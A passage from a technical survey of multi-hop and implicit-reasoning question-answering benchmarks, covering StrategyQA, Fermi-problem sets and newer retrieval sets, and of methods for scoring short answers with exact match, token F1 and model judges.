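| FRAMES | 824 | not recorded (2–15 articles) | short text or number, no yes/no | none, but links to the articles | article list, reasoning types |

MuSiQue is the best choice for testing how well a model reads supplied passages. Its distractors are the hardest to dismiss, and MuSiQue-Full also shows whether the model notices that a fact is missing. HotpotQA's distractor setting is a useful second test when the model should cite the sentences it relied on. Current models know much of Wikipedia, so running the same questions without the passages is a useful check. If the score hardly drops, the test measured recall rather than reading.

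FRAMES is the strongest of these sets for testing search, and the bridge questions in HotpotQA's full-wiki setting are a good supplement. Better retrieval can raise FRAMES scores considerably. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, answered 40.8% of the questions closed-book, 47.4% with four articles from a word-matching search, and 72.9% with all the listed articles. Newer models will score differently under all three conditions, but the comparison is worth repeating for any system because it separates failures to find the text from failures to use it.

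MuSiQue is less suitable for open-web search. Its questions are clear alongside the 20 paragraphs supplied with each, but a solver on the open web has to guess, for example, which Philipsburg a question refers to. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, told their workers to use complete names. MultiHop-RAG is an option for search outside Wikipedia, and *ParallelSearch* describes it as 2,556 queries over 609 news articles.

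Scores on search tests also depend on what the system searches. *ParallelSearch* uses a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for HotpotQA and its relatives, which keeps old answers valid. *PhantomEnvironments*, by Kabra and colleagues, builds a separate collection for each benchmark from its own gold and distractor paragraphs. Finding the right paragraph in these collections is much easier than finding it among five million, so the scores can't be compared with full-wiki results. Tests on the live web must exclude questions whose answers change over time, as *Beyond Semantic Similarity* did.

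For closed-book recall, 2WikiMultiHopQA has an advantage over the other sets because its triples list exactly which facts a model must know. *Triggering Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering in Language Models* (2023) uses only the compositional and inference questions, and turns each triple into a single-hop question. If the model fails one of these, it lacks the fact, and if it passes them all but misses the full question, it could not combine the facts. Leaving out the comparison questions also removes most of the points a model could get by guessing. Bamboogle's hand-written questions are a useful check that the result doesn't depend on template wording, but with 125 of them, they can reveal only large differences.

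## Benchmarks that leave the steps to be inferred

The questions in explicit benchmarks were written from text that already contained the chain, such as two linked paragraphs or two database triples. Such questions tend to repeat the text's words, which an implicit question must avoid, so Geva and colleagues never showed a passage to the people who wrote the questions for StrategyQA (2021). For their 2021 set of Fermi problems, Kalyan and colleagues gathered questions that quiz setters and others had already written, then added the steps. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 are also presented as tests of implicit or inferential reasoning, but most of them hide the evidence rather than the steps.

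### Writing a question from one word

Each StrategyQA question began with a single term, such as "silk", taken from the title of a popular Wikipedia page. A worker received the term, a short description of it and a yes or no answer, then wrote a question about the term that had this answer and listed the facts needed to reach it. The software chose the answers, favoring "yes" whenever "no" was ahead, so about 47% of the finished questions have the answer "yes". An automatic check rejected wording typical of explicit multi-hop questions, such as a sentence with several verbs. Geva and colleagues used 1,799 terms and accepted at most five questions for each.

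Every question was then tested on two groups of models, all versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The first group had five models with fixed training, and a question was rejected if at least four of them answered it correctly. The second had three models that were updated after every 1,000 questions by training on the StrategyQA questions collected so far, and a question was rejected if all three answered it correctly. The updates were meant to catch writers' habits. If writers kept using the same phrase in questions whose answer was "no", the models would learn the phrase and the filter would start rejecting such questions.

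The filters rejected 3,305 of the workers' questions, more than half, and accepted 2,835. Geva and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard it is to write good strategy questions, but some of the rejections are due to chance. If the models guessed at random and independently, at least four of five would be right 6 times in 32, and another three would all be right one time in eight. Guessing alone would therefore remove about 29% of the questions, and more if the models tended to make the same guesses. So a rejected question was not necessarily easy, and acceptance shows only that a question got past models from 2020.

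A second worker wrote the decomposition, and the software checked that every step fed into a later one and that the steps did not form a loop. Three workers then separately searched Wikipedia for paragraphs that answered each lookup step, and marked the steps that were operations. Workers at each stage could report mistakes from the stage before, and 55 questions were removed because their recorded answers were wrong, leaving 2,780. The project employed 29 question writers, 19 decomposers and 54 evidence matchers, and each finished example cost $4, or about $11,000 for the whole set.

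### What StrategyQA contains

The official split has 2,290 training questions and 490 test questions, written by different people so that learning one writer's habits in training doesn't help a model on the test. The questions average under ten words and 2.9 steps, about two of which require a lookup. Their wording is more varied than HotpotQA's, with the most common three-word sequence appearing in roughly 1% of questions, compared with 9.2% in HotpotQA. The strategies also vary. In a sample of 100 questions, 13% needed physical reasoning ("Can human nails carve a statue out of quartz?"), 11% biological, and 10% each historical and temporal.

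Geva and colleagues knew that yes/no answers limit what a model can output, but the format let them concentrate on making the questions complex. It also suits the questions, many of which are about whether something is possible, likely or sensible, and a solver can't copy "yes" out of a paragraph. The drawback is that a solver with no idea of the strategy can still guess right about half the time.

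Experts with web access reviewed the answers to 100 questions. They agreed with 94, disagreed with 2, and found 4 ambiguous or impossible to settle. In a separate test, experts answered 100 questions using Wikipedia and got 87% right. They missed 10% because they didn't find the evidence and 3% because the questions were ambiguous. The 87% is a fair estimate of what a careful person achieves, but it isn't a ceiling. The experts had written the paper, they averaged only 1.25 searches per question, and a model that has memorized more facts can do better. The 94% is the more useful limit, because differences between systems that score in the mid-nineties may be due to disputed answers.

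The annotated decompositions and evidence paragraphs are less reliable than the answers. Experts judged that 11 of 100 decompositions might depend on already knowing the answer, which the decomposers did know. The paragraphs matched by a single worker were sufficient for only 79 of 100 questions, and for 9 of the other 21 the experts thought that Wikipedia probably lacked the evidence. Combining the paragraphs chosen by all three workers raises the share of questions with sufficient evidence to about 88%, so anyone who gives a model the gold paragraphs should use the combined set.

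### Why a search for the question finds so little

Word-matching search works poorly on implicit questions because the evidence shares few words with them. One fact needed to answer "Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery?" is the melting point of the battery's material, but a paragraph about that material is unlikely to mention microwaves or cars.

Geva and colleagues measured this with recall at ten, the share of the gold paragraphs that appear among the first ten results. A word-matching search reached 17% with the question as the query and 28% with one query for each step of the recorded decomposition. Knowing the steps helps, but the search still misses most of the evidence. In a sample of 50 step queries, most failures arose because the search did not recognise synonyms. In others, the query lacked the key name because the step referred to it only as "#1".

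People did much better, finding 51% of the gold paragraphs from the question alone and 59% with the decomposition. They missed the rest partly because the same fact often appears in several places. When two workers matched evidence to the same step, both had chosen, on average, 43% of the paragraphs that either had chosen, and for whole pages the figure was 69%. A system that finds a different but adequate paragraph gets no credit, so recall on StrategyQA is useful for comparing search methods but is a poor absolute measure. Newer search methods that compare meanings should miss fewer synonyms, but they still need a query about melting points.

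### Same name, different test

Scores reported on StrategyQA can come from different test questions. *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* (2025), a paper on reasoning inside a model's hidden states, describes the dataset as 1,832 training and 458 evaluation questions. These add up to 2,290, the size of the official training set, so the evaluation questions are apparently a fifth of that set rather than the official test questions. Unless such a split also keeps the question writers separate between training and evaluation, it no longer protects against a model scoring well by learning the writers' habits.

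Putting StrategyQA's recorded facts in the prompt changes what the benchmark tests. *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026), which tests debates between models, supplies these facts and leaves out only the decomposition. For the question "Would a monocle be appropriate for a cyclop?" the recorded facts are that a cyclops has one eye and that a monocle helps one eye at a time. A solver given these facts no longer has to discover that the number of eyes matters and only has to make a short inference from them. That is reasonable to test, but it doesn't show whether the solver can infer a strategy. Readers therefore need to check a paper's prompt before treating its StrategyQA score as evidence about implicit questions.

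### Fermi problems

Kalyan and colleagues' collection consists of REALFP, which contains 928 real questions from web pages, quizzes and Olympiads, and SYNTHFP, which contains 10,000 questions generated by a program. Each question comes with a numerical answer in standard units, a list of supporting facts, and an explanation written as a small program that computes the answer. Expert annotators wrote the facts and programs for the real questions.

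The program for "How many litres of water does a school use each week?" has five lines:

- Q0, the school's water use per week, is Q1 × Q2.
- Q1, the number of days in a week, is 7.
- Q2, the school's water use per day, is Q3 × Q4.
- Q3, the water use of one student per day, is 18 litres.
- Q4, the number of students in the school, is 516.

Running the program gives 18 × 516 = 9,288 litres a day, and 7 × 9,288 = 65,016 litres a week. The programs use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and every number refers to a recorded fact, so an evaluator can run a model's program and inspect each number in it.

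Two of the sub-questions, Q3 and Q4, are themselves Fermi problems. A solver cannot look up the number of students in "a school" but can estimate it from the number of classes and the class size. This recursion is the main structural difference from StrategyQA, where each lookup step is supposed to end at a paragraph. The solver of a Fermi problem has to decide when to stop splitting questions. The numbers 18 and 516 are one annotator's choices, and the order-of-magnitude score, which counts powers of ten, is meant to allow for reasonable differences in such choices.

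Programs in REALFP typically have two sub-questions, though 176 questions need a deeper chain, with up to ten. Kalyan and colleagues kept 558 of the 928 questions for testing and split the rest equally between training and validation. They acknowledge that the recorded facts are not always accurate and that the questions lean heavily towards the United States.

They also defined three tasks, which differ in the text that accompanies the question:

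1. The model receives the question and exactly the facts it needs. For the school question, these are the three facts about days, litres and students.
2. The model receives 20 facts, most of which are distractors. Kalyan and colleagues took them from similar questions, after finding that randomly chosen distractors made the task no harder.
3. The model receives only the question.

In each task the model can either give the number directly or write a program, but only the third task tests whether it can infer unstated steps. In the first, the prompt states the relevant facts, such as that a school has 516 students, so the model only has to combine the numbers. The second also requires choosing the relevant facts, which makes it a reading test with distractors, much like HotpotQA's. Scores on the first two tasks belong with results on explicit questions, even though the questions themselves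 are implicit.

### How far to trust the Fermi answers

SYNTHFP is much larger than REALFP but a weaker test. A program filled 12 templates, such as "How many \$x fit in \$y?", with objects from a database of about 500 things and their volumes, weights and other measures. For about half the questions, it added a step by recording one object's size relative to another's. For example, the area of Indianapolis is given only as a multiple of the area of Nauru. Questions about fitting are implicit because their template doesn't mention volume, but other templates name the density or area that the solver needs. A model trained on SYNTHFP can also learn how to solve each of the 12 templates without ever inferring a strategy. T5, a language model from 2019, scored a perfect 1.00 on the first task with synthetic questions after training on them, and 0.14 on the same task with real ones. Kalyan and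 colleagues call SYNTHFP a sandbox, and a high score on it is weak evidence that a model can solve real Fermi problems.

The real questions also contain errors. Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, ran the question-only task and left out 2 of the 558 test questions because the gold answers were inaccurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, audited the 529 test questions that have a positive, finite answer and flagged 5.5% of them, about 29, as candidate errors. The answers to these 529 questions range from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, although the middle half lie between about 60 and 40 million. Papers on REALFP thus differ in which questions they include, and a few extreme items can dominate an average error that has no upper limit.

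A second source of Fermi questions is the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) turned 1,000 Science Olympiad questions into FermiEval, half for training and half for testing, to check whether the ranges models give for their estimates are well calibrated. Each item is a question and a power of ten, with no facts or program. Like REALFP's questions, these leave their steps unstated. For example, "How many pennies would it take to cover the state of Pennsylvania?" requires dividing the area of the state by the area of a penny.

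It also shows that the answer key needs checking. Pennsylvania covers about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny about 2.85 square centimetres, so covering the state would take roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ pennies. The recorded answer is 10¹³, about forty times too low. With no recorded program, a user can find such an error only by redoing the estimate.

### QuaRTz: one rule to apply

QuaRTz, which Yoran and colleagues also class as implicit, instead tests whether a system can apply general relationships to specific cases. Tafjord, Gardner and colleagues (2019) collected 400 sentences that each express such a relationship, for example that a sunscreen with a higher protection factor protects the skin for longer. Crowd workers then wrote two-choice questions about particular situations, such as which of two people is better protected when one wears the weaker sunscreen. Other workers reversed each question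 so that the opposite answer became correct, which brought the total to 3,864 questions. Three people who read the relevant sentence alongside each question scored 95% on average.

A solver has to find the right sentence, apply it to the situation, and notice when the question reverses the relationship. Tafjord and colleagues state that the questions do not require chaining. The label "implicit" also fits only part of the set. In a sample of 100 questions, about 35% needed common sense to connect the question with the rule, such as seeing that a broken air conditioner means a higher temperature. The sunscreen question needs no such connection, because it mentions both the protection factor and the protection.

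### Newer sets that hide the evidence

The 1,007 questions in *LakeQA* require an average of 13 documents each, which an agent must find among some 40 million files from Wikipedia and the US government's open-data site. *LakeQA* describes the intermediate steps as implicit, but its instructions for rewriting the questions concern file names. Annotators replaced a label such as "vadir-incidents" with a plain description, violent incidents in New York City public schools, so that the label would not lead straight to the data.

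The published sample task is to find the number of students in the school district of a city in Washington State. The question identifies the city by its land-grant university, by a county that borders Idaho and had fewer than 300,000 residents, and by good results in English tests between 2014 and 2018. It contains every condition, so it is explicit by the vocabulary test, but it doesn't specify which files hold the test results and the enrolment. A solver who knows that Washington State University is in Pullman can skip the four files of test results and look up the enrolment in Pullman's school district.

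The failures on LakeQA's 135-question subset partly reflect this difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 111 questions wrongly, and in 87 of them it had not opened a single required file. The same was true of only 39 of the 90 failures by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that search better still have to analyse what they find, but failing at either search or analysis does not show that a model was unable to think of the steps.

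In *ImpliRet*, the step to be inferred comes from the documents. For the question "Which bag costs \$1,600?", the right document may say that one bag costs \$2,000 and another is 20% cheaper. The question doesn't state the step the solver has to work out, but the document prompts it. Other questions depend on relative dates ("seven days ago") or landmarks that reveal a country. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,500 short chats or forum posts for each of six settings, with one question per document, which makes 9,000 in all. ImpliRet is hard because the evidence is difficult to find and recognise. The best of six search methods scored 14.9 on a ranking measure that would be 100 if the right document always came first. Given only the right document, OpenAI's o4-mini recovered 93% of the words of the answers, but this fell to 56% when 29 similar documents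 were added.

QUIT goes further and removes the answer from the text. Mozafari, Zamani and colleagues (*Inferential Question Answering*, 2026) built its passages from hints that describe a person or thing without naming it. If the question asks which Spanish-speaking footballer holds the most titles, a passage might mention Argentina, Barcelona and a World Cup victory, and the solver has to recognise Lionel Messi. The paper distinguishes the task from multi-hop question answering, because a solver doesn't need to combine passages, and from commonsense questions. QUIT belongs with the sets that hide the evidence. A word-matching search put a useful passage among its first ten results for 0.25% of the questions, compared with 72% when the collection was ordinary Wikipedia text.

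QUIT's size is a little misleading. It has 7,401 questions and 2.4 million passages, but the passages are every selection and ordering of each question's five hints, which gives 325 passages per question. Its makers kept a question for development or testing only if none of six small models could answer it without text. This is a useful guard against recall, and StrategyQA has no such filter.

PARSE, a set of 10,800 questions in Persian, is the hardest to classify. Mozafari, Mousavinasab and Jatowt (2026), in *Parse*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the questions, half of them labelled "multihop" and half "reasoning". The record for each question contains the answer and a difficulty level but no steps, and neither label indicates whether the wording states the steps. A user who wants only implicit questions would have to sort them by hand. The yes/no multi-hop questions that make a comparison also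 look unreliable. The six models tested scored between 45% and 60% on them under every style of prompt, while the strongest exceeded 90% on simple yes/no multi-hop questions. A model with 72 billion parameters did no better than one with 7 billion, so ambiguous questions or errors in the answer key are a likely cause of the low scores.

### Which set for which test

StrategyQA and the question-only task of REALFP are the best choices for testing whether a model can infer the steps. StrategyQA covers more kinds of strategy and records evidence for each step, but its yes-or-no answers are much easier to guess than REALFP's Fermi estimates. Both have been online since 2021, so a model may answer correctly from memory. FermiEval can supplement REALFP when a test needs more questions, if someone checks its answer key first. ImpliRet and QUIT test search by isolating the retrieval of indirect evidence,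 and LakeQA suits agents that also have to analyse tables.

In the table below, the third column shows whether the wording of the question gives the steps.

| Set | Questions | Steps in the wording? | Hops | Answers | Text supplied | Annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 2,780 | mostly not | 2.9 on average | yes/no | none, but Wikipedia is the intended source | facts, decomposition, evidence paragraphs for each step |
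| REALFP | 928 | no | typically 2 sub-questions, up to 10 | number | needed facts, 20 facts, or none, depending on the task | facts, executable program |
| SYNTHFP | 10,000 | partly | set by 12 templates | number | as for REALFP | facts, executable program |
| FermiEval | 1,000 | no | not recorded | power of ten | none | none |
| QuaRTz | 3,864 | partly | 1 | choice of two | 400 general sentences | matching sentence, properties compared |
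| LakeQA | 1,007 | yes | 13 documents on average | short text, number or date | none, but search over 40 million files | documents, chain of sub-questions |
| ImpliRet | 9,000 | prompted by the document | not recorded | short text | search over 1,500 documents, or up to 30 in the prompt | matching document |
| QUIT | 7,401 | not multi-hop | not recorded | short text | search over 2.4 million passages | relevance of each passage |
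| PARSE | 10,800 | not recorded | not recorded | yes/no, choice of four, or short text | none | difficulty level |

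## Scoring short text answers

Most answers in the explicit benchmarks are names, dates or short phrases. Each question usually has one right answer, but people can write it in several ways. A scorer should accept all of these and nothing else.

The two standard metrics, exact match (EM) and token F1, come from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading benchmark whose answers are short spans from Wikipedia passages. EM is 1 if an answer equals the gold answer and 0 otherwise, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Both suited the systems of the time, which copied answers from the passage and so usually matched the gold wording. Language models write answers in their own words, so many correct answers now score poorly. Researchers still use the metrics because they cost almost nothing to run, give the same result every time and allow comparison with older papers. Yoran and colleagues, for example,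 scored the text answers in their explicit sets with F1 and used EM for questions with only two possible answers.

### How a scorer compares two answers

The scorer first normalises both answers, to remove differences that rarely affect the meaning. HotpotQA's script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, does this in four steps:

1. Change capital letters to lower case.
2. Delete punctuation.
3. Remove the words "a", "an" and "the".
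4. Reduce each run of spaces to one and drop spaces at the ends.

After these steps, "The Sacramento Kings." and "sacramento kings" are identical. The order matters because an answer such as "A.I." would lose its first letter if articles were removed before full stops.

Normalisation also has side effects. Deleting a hyphen joins the words on either side, so "Sci-Fi Channel" becomes "scifi channel" and doesn't match "Sci Fi Channel". Deleting a decimal point turns 3.5 into 35, so the scorer accepts one for the other. The script removes only the punctuation marks on an English keyboard, so the long dash in "1914–1918" stays, and it doesn't convert letters such as "ł" to plain ones.

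EM is 1 if the two normalised answers are identical. For F1, suppose the system's answer has *p* words, the gold answer has *g* words, and they share *s* words, where a repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both:

- precision = *s* / *p*
- recall = *s* / *g*
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2*s* / (*p* + *g*)

One question in 2WikiMultiHopQA asks for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*, and the gold answer is "Małgorzata Braunek". If a system answers "Braunek", precision is 1/1 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. EM is 0, although the answer is right. If the gold answer to another question is "17 May 1980" and a system answers "18 May 1980", precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is again 0.67 and EM is again 0, but this answer is wrong.

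| System's answer | Gold answer | EM | F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braunek | Małgorzata Braunek | 0 | 0.67 | yes |
| Malgorzata Braunek | Małgorzata Braunek | 0 | 0.50 | yes |
| The director's mother is the Polish actress Małgorzata Braunek. | Małgorzata Braunek | 0 | 0.44 | yes |
| 18 May 1980 | 17 May 1980 | 0 | 0.67 | no |
| May 17, 1980 | 17 May 1980 | 0 | 1.00 | yes |
| 17/5/1980 | 17 May 1980 | 0 | 0.00 | yes |

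An average F1 of 67 therefore doesn't mean that a system answered 67% of the questions correctly. Full sentences lower the scores most. If a sentence contains the whole gold answer, recall is 1, but every extra word lowers precision. The sentence in the table, which has seven words after normalisation, gets an F1 of 0.44, and a twenty-word sentence with the same name in it would get 0.18. EM is 0 for any sentence.

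### Aliases and yes/no answers

A scorer can recover some of these losses by comparing the system's answer with several gold answers and keeping the best score. SQuAD does this with at least three human answers for each development and test question. Even so, scoring one person's answer against the others gave only 77.0% EM and 86.8% F1. Most mismatches came from optional words, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

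Multi-hop benchmarks more often record one gold answer and a list of aliases, or other names for the same thing. MuSiQue has a field for aliases, but it can be empty. For a question about who first broadcast the show with a character called Captain Apollo, the gold answer is "Sci-Fi Channel", with no alias, so "Syfy", the channel's present name, gets no credit. HotpotQA's script takes one gold answer and no aliases. 2WikiMultiHopQA added aliases in a later version of its scorer, for all compositional and inference questions and for comparisons that involve countries or citizenship. Two papers that use different versions can therefore report different scores for the same answers.

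Databases are an easy source of aliases, though the lists go out of date. Freebase, a public database that closed in 2016, listed Joe Robbie Stadium, Pro Player Stadium and Land Shark Stadium as other names for Miami's Sun Life Stadium, which has been called Hard Rock Stadium since 2016. Aliases help EM more than F1, because each extra name gives a wrong answer another chance to share a word with the gold list and earn partial credit under F1.

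HotpotQA's script gives an answer zero on both metrics if the normalised prediction or gold answer is "yes", "no" or "noanswer" and the two are not identical. Without this rule, a system could answer "yes or no" to every yes/no question and get an F1 of 0.5. The rule also gives zero to "Yes, both bands had three members" when the gold answer is "yes". In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra and colleagues applied this rule to HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and CofCA, and used MuSiQue's way of computing F1 for their other benchmarks. This is normal practice, but it means that F1 columns in the same table may follow different rules.

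### Scoring the cited sentences too

HotpotQA also scores the sentences that a system cites as supporting facts. The script compares the set of cited sentences with the gold set. Precision is the share of cited sentences that are gold, recall is the share of gold sentences that the system cited, and supporting-fact EM is 1 only if the sets are identical. The joint scores combine the evidence with the answer:

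- joint precision = answer precision × supporting-fact precision
- joint recall = answer recall × supporting-fact recall
- joint F1 = the harmonic mean of joint precision and joint recall
- joint EM = answer EM × supporting-fact EM

An example question from Yang and colleagues asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album *Apple*. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the gold evidence has five sentences. Suppose a system answers "the rock band Malfunkshun" and cites four of the five sentences plus one irrelevant one. Answer precision is 1/3 and recall is 1. Supporting-fact precision and recall are both 0.8. Joint precision is then 0.27, joint recall 0.8 and joint F1 0.40, while joint EM is 0.

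The script computes these values for each question before averaging, so readers can't calculate joint F1 from the two separate averages in a paper. It divides by the total number of questions, so a missing answer counts as wrong. Joint EM is too strict to be much use. When Yang and colleagues compared crowd workers with one another on 1,000 questions, the workers reached a joint F1 of 82.6 but a joint EM of only 52.3, partly because people disagree about which sentences belong to the evidence. Joint F1 is better for a system that must show its sources, although citing the right sentences doesn't prove that the system used them.

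### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that reads the question, the gold answer and the system's answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. It can accept "Braunek", "17/5/1980" and a full sentence, all of which EM rejects. The prompt usually defines the grades and gives examples. A prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the gold answer is Malia and Sasha Obama, the names in reverse order are correct, but "Malia" alone is incorrect, and so is a list that adds a third daughter called Susan. Answers that avoid the question, such as "I don't know", count as not attempted.

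A mixed procedure accepts every exact normalised match and sends only the remaining answers to a judge. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used it in *REALHOP* to score 16 models on long-document questions whose answers are names or identifiers, with the judge model and prompt fixed in advance. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that scores barely differed between judging every answer and judging only those that EM rejects, on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and two single-passage reading sets. The mixed procedure needs fewer judge calls, and the part of the score that comes from exact matches is the same on every run.

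Using a judge can change which system looks better, because a system can be right more often yet match the gold answer's wording less often. On about 1,100 HotpotQA questions, Ho and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, matched the gold answer exactly 56.4% of the time and Qwen 2 72B, a much larger Alibaba model, 38.4%. When a judge reviewed the answers that failed exact match, Gemma scored 88.7% and Qwen 91.5%. The judge was a newer Qwen model, but one from Meta ranked the two in the same order. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Gemma led by nearly 20 points on exact match and trailed by about 10 with the Qwen judge.

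### How well the scores agree with people

Ho and colleagues also compared the scoring methods with human marks. They took 50 questions from each of the four datasets and threw out 39 of the 200 because the gold answer was wrong. For the other 161, one of two graders marked the answers of eight models, 1,288 answers in all. The correlation with the human marks was 0.22 for EM, 0.40 for F1 (counting an F1 of at least 0.5 as correct) and 0.85 for the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. A 7-billion-parameter judge from Mistral reached 0.65.

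The EM figure is probably too low, because the hand-graded sample seems to contain a much higher share of answers that EM rejects than the benchmarks do. None of the hand-graded answers from Llama 3.1 70B matched exactly, although the model matched 61% of the gold answers in the larger sample from one of the datasets.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) counted the two kinds of error separately in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. In a pilot with questions from HotpotQA and two trivia sets, people judged 115 answers correct and 26 wrong. EM rejected 48 of the correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the wrong ones. Accepting any answer that contained a gold answer cut the wrong rejections to 19 but let in 2 wrong answers. EM's misses came from paraphrases, incomplete lists of gold answers and partly wrong gold answers. Long sentences were not the main cause, because the systems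 had been told to give only a concise answer.

For a larger test, Feng and colleagues used 998 answers that five systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave to single-hop trivia questions. Two people labelled 400 of these by looking up the facts, without seeing the gold answers. Their agreement was κ = 0.74, and a third person settled the disagreements. The final labels were 272 correct and 112 incorrect. The table shows how much credit correct answers lost and incorrect answers received under each scorer, weighted to represent the whole set.

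| Scorer | Credit withheld from correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 82% | 1% |
| Token F1 | 67% | 7% |
| Answer contains a gold answer | 28% | 6% |
| Judge, correct or incorrect | 20% | 3% |
| Judge, five-point scale | 16% | 7% |

About half of the correct answers contained a gold answer but didn't equal it, which is why EM did so much worse here than in the pilot. EM's 1% in the last column supports the mixed procedure, because an exact match is almost always a correct answer. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) tested the other half of the procedure on questions about images. A judge reviewed only the answers that the official scorers had rejected, and people checked 570 of its decisions. The human majority considered 97.6% of the answers it accepted acceptable, and the judge accepted 95.5% of the answers that the majority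 considered acceptable.

Good LLM judges now agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with human graders on 1,994 items, each marked by three people. Pairs of people agreed at an average of κ = 0.80, and 27 of the judges came close enough to that level to count as human-like. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol gave the same grade as human annotators to 90–93% of the answers from four models, and ranked the models in the same order.

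Ranking systems is easier than marking single answers. In *CUS-QA* (2025), simple word- and letter-overlap measures correlated above 0.85 with human marks across whole systems on text questions, while even judges reached only about 0.6–0.8 on individual answers. A string metric can therefore be adequate for a leaderboard if all systems answer in the same style, but the Gemma and Qwen results show that it can mislead when styles differ.

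### Errors that judges make

Answers with several parts are the hardest to score. In Ho and colleagues' study, the best judge's correlation with people was 0.90 for numbers and 0.86 for names but only 0.35 for occupations, though the last figure rests on 72 answers. One model was asked which profession two film-makers shared and listed actor, screenwriter, director, producer and singer. The gold answer was "actor". The judge accepted the list, but the human grader didn't. The judge also accepted "hip hop artist" for a man whose gold answer was wrestler, actor and hip hop musician. Grading each entry separately works better. *ListQA* (2026) had a judge mark 3,313 list entries one by one, and the judge agreed with people on 92.8% of them.

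Some judges are too strict and others too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a set of questions about statutes, the judge wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%, often because an answer was true but less detailed than the gold one. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, most of the judge's errors were wrong acceptances. Such a bias shifts every score, and it distorts a comparison if one system tends to give vaguer answers than another.

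Faulty gold answers also lead judges to score answers wrongly. On 26 factually correct answers that didn't fit the gold list, Feng and colleagues found that judges given only the list awarded about 0.3 points out of 1 on average, while judges also given facts from Wikipedia awarded 0.65 to 0.78. In the Captain Apollo example, a judge given only "Sci-Fi Channel" would probably reject "ABC", the network that broadcast the original series in 1978. However, Feng and colleagues' own fact-checking grader cost about four times as much as a plain judge and was less accurate on answers that the dataset already marked as correct.

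Other errors come from the judge itself. In Feng and colleagues' tests, 79–89% of the answers that received a "cannot judge" verdict were correct, so counting these verdicts as wrong would lower the score unfairly. Repeated runs of the same judge gave scores that differed by about 0.02 per answer on average, which hardly affects a benchmark average but can decide a close comparison. Performance can also vary by language. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), agreement ranged from κ = 0.65 for riddles in Swahili to 0.98 for those in Belarusian and Catalan.

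Judges' favouritism towards their own answers seems to be a small problem when they have a gold answer. Ho and colleagues counted cases in which a model accepted its own answer while six other judges all rejected it. These made up 5.8% of the answers that EM had rejected for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and less than 1% for three other models. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, GPT-5.6-Sol scored its own answers 2.0 points higher than human markers did and the other three models' answers 0.9 to 1.5 points higher, a difference too small to prove favouritism. Using a judge that is not among the tested systems avoids the problem.

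### An order of work

The easiest improvement is to fix the answer format before running anything. The prompt should ask for only the answer, as a short phrase, and specify the form of dates and numbers. If a model needs to reason first, it can put its answer on a marked final line for a program to extract. This removes the full sentences that sharply lower both EM and F1, but it doesn't solve the problem of scoring paraphrases, as Feng and colleagues' pilot shows.

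Evaluators should run the benchmark's own scorer with its normalisation unchanged and report exact match (EM) and F1, along with the scorer's name and version, so that readers can compare the results with earlier papers. They should then add aliases from the dataset or a database and accept any answer that exactly matches one of them. List answers and occupations need a rule for missing and extra items, written before anyone sees the results, because human graders will need the same rule.

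The remaining answers should go to a judge model, along with the question, the gold answer and its aliases. The prompt doesn't need to be long. In Ho and colleagues' tests, all three judges agreed with people more closely when the prompt left out either the worked examples or the source passages. The judge's version and prompt should stay the same for all systems, since a company can change a hosted model without notice.

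The last step is to check a sample by hand. A second judge helps to choose the sample, because *CulturalRiddles* found that people disagree more often about the answers on which two judges disagree. Feng and colleagues similarly labelled all 167 answers on which their grader and the other judges differed, plus 233 chosen at random from the other 831. They weighted each random answer by 831/233, or about 3.6, so that the disputed answers don't dominate the estimate.

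The sample can also be used to correct the score. If *a* is the true share of correct answers, *r* the share of correct answers that the scorer rejects and *w* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then the reported score is *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w*. Solving for *a* gives (score − *w*) / (1 − *r* − *w*). In *Beyond Case Law*, people accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge only 62.1%. The judge had rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted 3.2% of the wrong ones, and the formula corrects 0.621 to 0.72. Each system needs its own estimates of *r* and *w*, because both rates depend on how the system phrases its answers. These estimates are also rough. If a hand check of 100 correct answers finds that the judge rejected 15, the 95% margin of error on that rate is about ±7 percentage points.

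## Scoring yes/no answers and numerical estimates

Yes/no answers and numbers can be phrased in only a few ways, so a short program can score them without a model judge. Yes/no questions are still hard to score because random guessing is right about half the time. Estimates for Fermi questions almost never equal the gold answer, so the scorer needs a rule for how close an estimate must be to count as correct.

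### Accuracy and its floor

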